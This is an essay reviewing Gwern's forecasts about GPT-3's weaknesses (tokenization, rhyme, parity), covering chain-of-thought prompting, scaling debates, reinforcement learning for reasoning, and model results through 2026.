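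GPT-4 was asked to decode messages in which each letter had been shifted 13 places along the alphabet. It decoded 51% of them when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. Tokenization could be part of the reason ciphers are hard, but it doesn't obviously explain that gap. It is an even weaker explanation when the task is to reorder whole words, which doesn't require knowing their letters. GPT-4 put the words of a reversed sentence back in order 97% of the time if the result was a likely sentence, and 53% if it wasn't.

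The acronym test comes closest to separating the two causes. McCoy and colleagues used only seven-letter, two-token words for both the input and the answer. GPT-3.5 still formed 39% of the acronyms correctly when the answer was a common word and 18% when it was rare. The gap was smaller for GPT-4, at 76% and 67%.

But probability doesn't explain every failure. All the answers in OpenAI's letter puzzles came from the same list of common words, yet GPT-3 scored 67% on one puzzle and almost zero on another. Adding hash signs to numbers made GPT-3.5 much better at addition, though a number with hash signs in it is hardly a more probable answer than a plain one. McCoy and colleagues themselves accept that tokens may make letters harder to access. Gwern was right about a real cause, but a failure at a letter or number task doesn't by itself show that BPE caused it. o1 still did worse when the answer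 was improbable, with accuracy on ciphers ranging from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

### Rhyme

Gwern's forecast about rhyme was his boldest, because he expected neither prompts nor scale to help much. He seems to have been right about prompts, at least for GPT-3. Many users tried to make it rhyme, partly to prove him wrong, and got common rhymes that it had probably memorized. It failed when they asked for new rhymes or chose the words themselves. DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and also used BPE, couldn't write rhyming poetry either.

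Gwern's own experiments make the diagnosis less certain. He tried separating the letters, and he tried adding pronunciations in the International Phonetic Alphabet, which GPT-3 knew for more English words than he had expected. Neither produced the kind of improvement he had seen with anagrams and sums. If hidden letters were the whole problem, we would expect some of this to work. Gwern could reply that a few lines of phonetic text in a prompt are no substitute for training on visible letters or sounds. That may be true, but then we can't use the failed prompts to judge whether BPE was the cause.

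The obvious alternative explanation for GPT-3's trouble with rhyme was that it couldn't plan ahead. A poet can choose the rhyming word first and build the line towards it, while GPT-3 adds one token at a time and can't revise. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, as it completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". They found internal activity that represented "rabbit" as a possible ending before the model wrote the first word of the second line. When they suppressed that activity, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". So a model that reads tokens instead of letters, and writes them one at a time, can still plan a rhyme.

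At the end of 2022, ChatGPT was rhyming readily, often without being asked. As a forecast about later models, Gwern's "only minor improvements" was wrong. It's harder to attribute the improvement to scale, because companies also changed the training data and added instruction tuning, and nobody has separated these effects for rhyme.

Gwern later conceded that larger models can memorize more rhyming pairs, which would explain fluent verse with ordinary words. "Rabbit" and "habit" are common enough for a model to have memorized the pair. If this explanation is right, models should keep having trouble rhyming rare or invented words. A good test would compare how well models that differ only in their encoding rhyme such words.

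### Should developers have dropped BPE?

Gwern thought it was time to give up BPE and accept the extra computation. If using characters made a text three times as long, the part of the computation that grows with the square of its length would increase ninefold. He also suggested options that need less computation, such as varying how the same text is split into tokens during training, or mixing in a small share of text encoded as characters.

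Developers mostly kept BPE for words but changed how it handles numbers. Google's PaLM, Meta's first two Llama models and Mistral gave each digit its own token, according to Singh and Strouse, while OpenAI moved to groups of three digits. Llama 3 did the same. Claude 2.1 still used ordinary BPE for numbers in 2023. In 2026, Ni still called BPE the most significant barrier to representing numbers faithfully. Companies don't disclose every detail of their newest models, but the general switch to characters that Gwern wanted hasn't happened.

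A tokenizer is very hard to replace after a model has been trained, because the model learns everything in terms of its tokens. Developers therefore have to choose the encoding before the most expensive stage of training. Ni notes that people working with an existing model are largely limited to training it further on number problems or writing better prompts.

Meta's Byte Latent Transformer, from 2024, reads bytes instead of tokens, groups them into patches of varying length, and spends less computation on predictable text. At 8 billion parameters, it roughly matched a Llama 3 model trained with the same amount of computation, and it scored 99.9% on two spelling tests that the BPE models did badly on. This supports Gwern's claims that BPE does damage and that models can avoid it without much more computation, at least at that size. Singh and Strouse suspect that models without tokenizers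 will have biases of their own. They also describe the experiment that would settle the question for arithmetic, training the same model on the same data with several ways of splitting numbers. But a more compact encoding fits more text into the same number of tokens, so the comparison can hold either the tokens or the text constant, not both.

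## Problems that need several steps, and what larger models added

GPT-3 failed at parity, the test of whether a binary string such as 1101 has an odd number of 1s, even with better formatting that put spaces between the digits. It mostly copied the previous line of the prompt, and its probabilities stayed near 50:50. Gwern thought the cause was the fixed amount of computation per token, and the Nonfiction page links to a mathematical proof that seems to support him.

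### Why parity is hard for a transformer

GPT-3 is a transformer, a network of layers in which each position in the text gathers information from earlier positions. This mechanism, called self-attention, averages over those positions with weights that depend on their content. GPT-3 has 96 layers, however many digits the string has.

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proves its strongest result for a simplified transformer with "hard" attention, where each attention unit reads only the position with the highest score. Fixing a small share of the digits can direct the units' attention to those digits, so that the output depends on only a limited number of the others, however long the string is. Flipping any digit changes the parity, so the network must get some long strings wrong.

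Hahn proved a weaker result for real transformers, which use "soft" attention that spreads over many positions. Changing one digit in a string of length n changes the network's final output by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. One more 1 can raise the share of 1s from 50% to 60% in a string of ten digits, but only from 50% to 50.1% in a string of a thousand, even though the answer has to flip in both cases. The network's confidence therefore falls towards 50% as strings get longer. Hahn could not show that its accuracy must fall too, and says that proving limits as strong as those for hard attention would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

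The theorem can't explain GPT-3's 50:50, though the two sound similar. Both results concern very long strings and a network of fixed size. Hahn points out that for any maximum length, someone could build a transformer that gets every shorter string right. Gwern was answering another user's question, whose examples had at most twelve digits.

In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022), Chiang and Cholak then built by hand a two-layer transformer that computes parity correctly at any length. The first layer averages the digits, which gives k/n, where k is the number of 1s and n is the length of the string. The network finds position k by comparing this average with each position's number divided by n. The second layer checks whether that position is odd or even, using position codes that alternate between +1 and −1. The margin in favor of the right answer is tiny for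 long strings, as Hahn's result requires, but a standard rescaling step can enlarge it. The network made no mistakes on strings of up to 1,000 digits. However, the transformers that Chiang and Cholak trained on parity in the ordinary way failed to learn it.

So the difficulty lies in learning the solution. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) traced it to the fact that flipping any digit flips the answer. A transformer that computes such a function on long strings has to be at a very steep minimum, where slight changes to its parameters make it much worse, and training seldom settles there. Gwern's explanation therefore needs amending. Two layers are enough to compute parity, so GPT-3 probably had enough computation but never learned to use it for this task.

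### Writing out the steps

Gwern suggested that GPT-3 might manage parity if the prompt turned it into a series of steps, which he called "somewhat cheating". The natural way to do this is to keep a running parity, which starts at 0, flips at each 1 and stays the same at each 0. For 1101 this gives 1, 0, 0, 1, and the last value is the answer. Each step needs only the previous value and the next digit, and a longer string takes more steps, so the model does more computation.

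One user tried something similar in 2020, with an invented notation for working out parity two digits at a time. GPT-3 followed the procedure with occasional mistakes and "almost" got the answer. Even occasional mistakes add up over many steps. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will get all twelve steps right about 78% of the time, and a hundred steps right only about 13% of the time.

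Later experiments trained transformers on the steps directly. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to find the parity of the first half of a string. It learned efficiently even when that half was 200 digits long, provided it was trained to write out the running parities. Abbe and colleagues argue that without this step-by-step work, the training needed grows exponentially with the length.

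*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under hard attention, the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to the length of the string. In experiments on strings of up to 500 digits, transformers still succeeded when they wrote only every second or third running parity, but not when they skipped many more. Replacing the parities with dots, which gave the transformers extra time but recorded no intermediate results, helped much less, even when the rows of dots were much longer than the string.

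### From game characters to "Let's think step by step"

Hobbyists were using written-out steps well before researchers measured their effect. Gwern's "inner monologue (AI)" directory lists 4chan threads from 2020 in which people got GPT-3 to do arithmetic in conversation with characters such as Lilly, from the visual novel *Katawa Shoujo*. These reports were anecdotal, and people had reason to post their successes and leave out their failures.

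Jason Wei and colleagues at Google measured the effect of showing models worked examples in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). They gave models eight solved word problems, either with only the answers or with a few sentences of working as well, and then asked new questions. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, including the working raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM from 17.9% to 56.9%.

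They also tested parity with a coin-flip problem. A coin starts heads up, each of several people either flips it or leaves it alone, and the model has to say whether it is still heads up. The examples in the prompt involved two people. When a question involved four, PaLM was close to chance if it answered directly and about 90% accurate if it wrote out the steps.

The benefit appeared mainly in models with about 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models tended to write fluent steps that made no sense. GPT-3 was just large enough to benefit, which may be why hobbyists discovered the method on it rather than on GPT-2.

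In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Takeshi Kojima and colleagues then dropped the examples and simply added "Let's think step by step" before the answer. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, the accuracy of an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. "Let's think" alone reached only 57.5%. These results strongly support Gwern's warning about bad prompts, since anyone who had tested the model with direct questions would have missed most of what it could do. Here too, small models gained little.

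### The dispute over scale

Gwern expected larger models to keep improving. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, he noted that GPT-3's loss, its average error in predicting text, had fallen about as much as the trend from smaller models implied. He thought scaling to trillions of parameters would be possible and useful. From "eyeballing the graphs", he expected models to solve benchmarks such as WinoGrande, which tests common sense through ambiguous pronouns, by the time they had 10 trillion parameters. He admitted that the curves did not show which abilities would emerge, or when.

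OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande, up from 77.7% for GPT-3. People score about 94%, so GPT-4 closed more than half of the gap. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's size, so nobody outside the company can check whether the forecast was right about scale.

In *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* (2020), the blogger nostalgebraist called the model "just a bigger GPT-2" and questioned what it was learning from OpenAI's solved examples. The arithmetic prompts contained 50 of them, more than anyone who can add would need to understand the task.

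nostalgebraist made the argument more fully a year later, in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021). The post accepted that loss would keep falling with more data and computation, and that a perfect predictor of text would have a large fraction of human abilities. nostalgebraist disagreed with enthusiasts about how much computation a noticeable gain in intelligence would take. The trend matters a great deal if each gain takes ten times the computation, but is irrelevant if it takes 10¹⁰⁰ times. Enthusiasts cited the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 as evidence of the faster pace, but nostalgebraist doubted that it showed this.

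Gwern had given the reason himself. A prompt tests both whether a model can do a task and whether it can guess which task the tester means. Larger models guess better, so their scores would rise even if their ability to do the task stayed the same. On most of OpenAI's tests, GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each task. Prompting could not show whether GPT-3 was far more capable than its scores suggested or the extra size had added very little.

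This is a good objection. If bad prompting might explain GPT-3's failures, it might also explain GPT-2's, so the difference between their scores is weaker evidence about scale. The objection doesn't prove that scale failed, though, and nostalgebraist thought that even careful prompting would probably not get much out of the smallest GPT-2.

nostalgebraist's own forecasts were bolder. Larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal", and not smart in any way that GPT-2 was not. They would produce text that sounded more like abstract reasoning, and little would come of it. By the time the post appeared, in November 2021, nostalgebraist no longer endorsed all of it, and had added a note about early results from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, in which some abilities jumped suddenly at around 100 billion parameters.

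### Size, training and tools

Few public experiments vary only a model's size, but comparing models within a family comes close. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, tested seven sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on every product of two numbers up to 99. The models had to reply with only the answer.

| Parameters | Correct up to 99 × 99 | Largest n with no errors up to n × n |
|---|---|---|
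| 0.5 billion | 55.0% | 0 |
| 1.5 billion | 75.9% | 20 |
| 3 billion | 79.3% | 15 |
| 7 billion | 93.2% | 22 |
| 14 billion | 97.1% | 26 |
| 32 billion | 98.6% | 33 |
| 72 billion | 98.6% | 42 |

The kinds of errors also changed. The smallest model answered 1 × 1 with 2, while the 32-billion-parameter model answered 34 × 29 with 1006 instead of 986, which looks like a carrying error. Accuracy in small models also depended slightly on how often the numbers occurred in web text, but in the largest it hardly did. Sato reads this as a shift from memorizing products to calculating them. Part of the change may only be because the large models made so few mistakes, but the change is still evidence against the view that scale just makes old abilities more reliable.

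Prompt wording mattered here too. Across five wordings, the error-free range of the 14-billion-parameter model varied from 26 to 43, while that of the 72-billion-parameter model varied from 40 to 45. With its best wording, the smaller model did about as well as the larger one.

Instruction tuning made models' abilities easier to elicit, as with the newer GPT-3 that Alexander tested on Marcus's prompts. The larger change for mathematics was reinforcement learning on written-out reasoning. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. OpenAI's o1 popularized such reasoning models in 2024. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported applying reinforcement learning to a base model of 671 billion parameters, with no worked solutions from people. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school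 competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% with no change in the number of parameters, so size can't explain the gain.

Size still helped: a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached only 47.0% when DeepSeek gave it similar training. The two base models also differed in their training data, so size may not account for the whole gap. A model of the same size as the Qwen model reached 72.6% after training on solutions written by DeepSeek's large reasoning model. A small model could evidently carry out reasoning that it had trouble discovering for itself.

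Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, tested whether this kind of training gives models reasoning abilities that their base models lack. Reasoning models solved more problems than their base models with one attempt per problem, but with many attempts, sometimes hundreds, the base models solved as many or more. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a few of those successes could be luck, but the researchers also found valid reasoning among them. The result matches Gwern's point that sampling can reveal hidden knowledge, though here reinforcement learning draws out that knowledge, as a good prompt did in his account. The experiments used fairly small open models, and longer training may add abilities that the base model lacks.

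Tools help differently, by doing the calculation outside the model. A model that sends every multiplication to a calculator can avoid getting any wrong, but Sato notes that it may do an easy-looking sum itself or mishandle the calculator's result.

nostalgebraist was wrong that little would come of abstract reasoning in these models, though that forecast concerned larger language models, and the steepest gains in mathematics came with a new kind of training. Gwern had allowed for this in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, where he described models like GPT-3 as components that developers could plug into other systems, including reinforcement learning. On the evidence so far, scale made written reasoning useful and reinforcement learning made it much more dependable.

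### The record in 2026

In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where problems require proofs with many steps. They scored 35 of 42 points. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026) reports that the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores a year later. After these results, the claim that language models cannot carry out long chains of logic is no longer plausible.

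Newer models can still fail at simple procedures when they answer immediately. Sato found that GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, correctly identified whether the number of 1s was even or odd in every binary string of up to four digits, but said it was odd in 11000. It also said that a string of eleven parentheses was balanced, which is impossible with an odd number. The way the text is encoded may have contributed to the first error. If GPT-5.2 splits numbers as GPT-4 did, it receives 11000 as two pieces, 110 and 00, and must have learned how many 1s each contains.

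Written reasoning did not always help. In the web interface, the version of GPT-5.2 that reasons before answering often misjudged a similar string of parentheses, although Sato gives no error rate. On longer tasks, small errors accumulate, as they did for GPT-3, unless the model corrects them.

It is also unclear how much the written steps contribute. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes research in which removing half of a model's reasoning barely hurt its performance. Weiyan Shi, one of the researchers, warned that the steps "may not be linked to the final output". That is a good reason not to treat them as a faithful account of how a model reached its answer, but they may still be useful. The transformers that Amiri and colleagues trained on parity could also leave out half of their steps, but failed when they left out many more.
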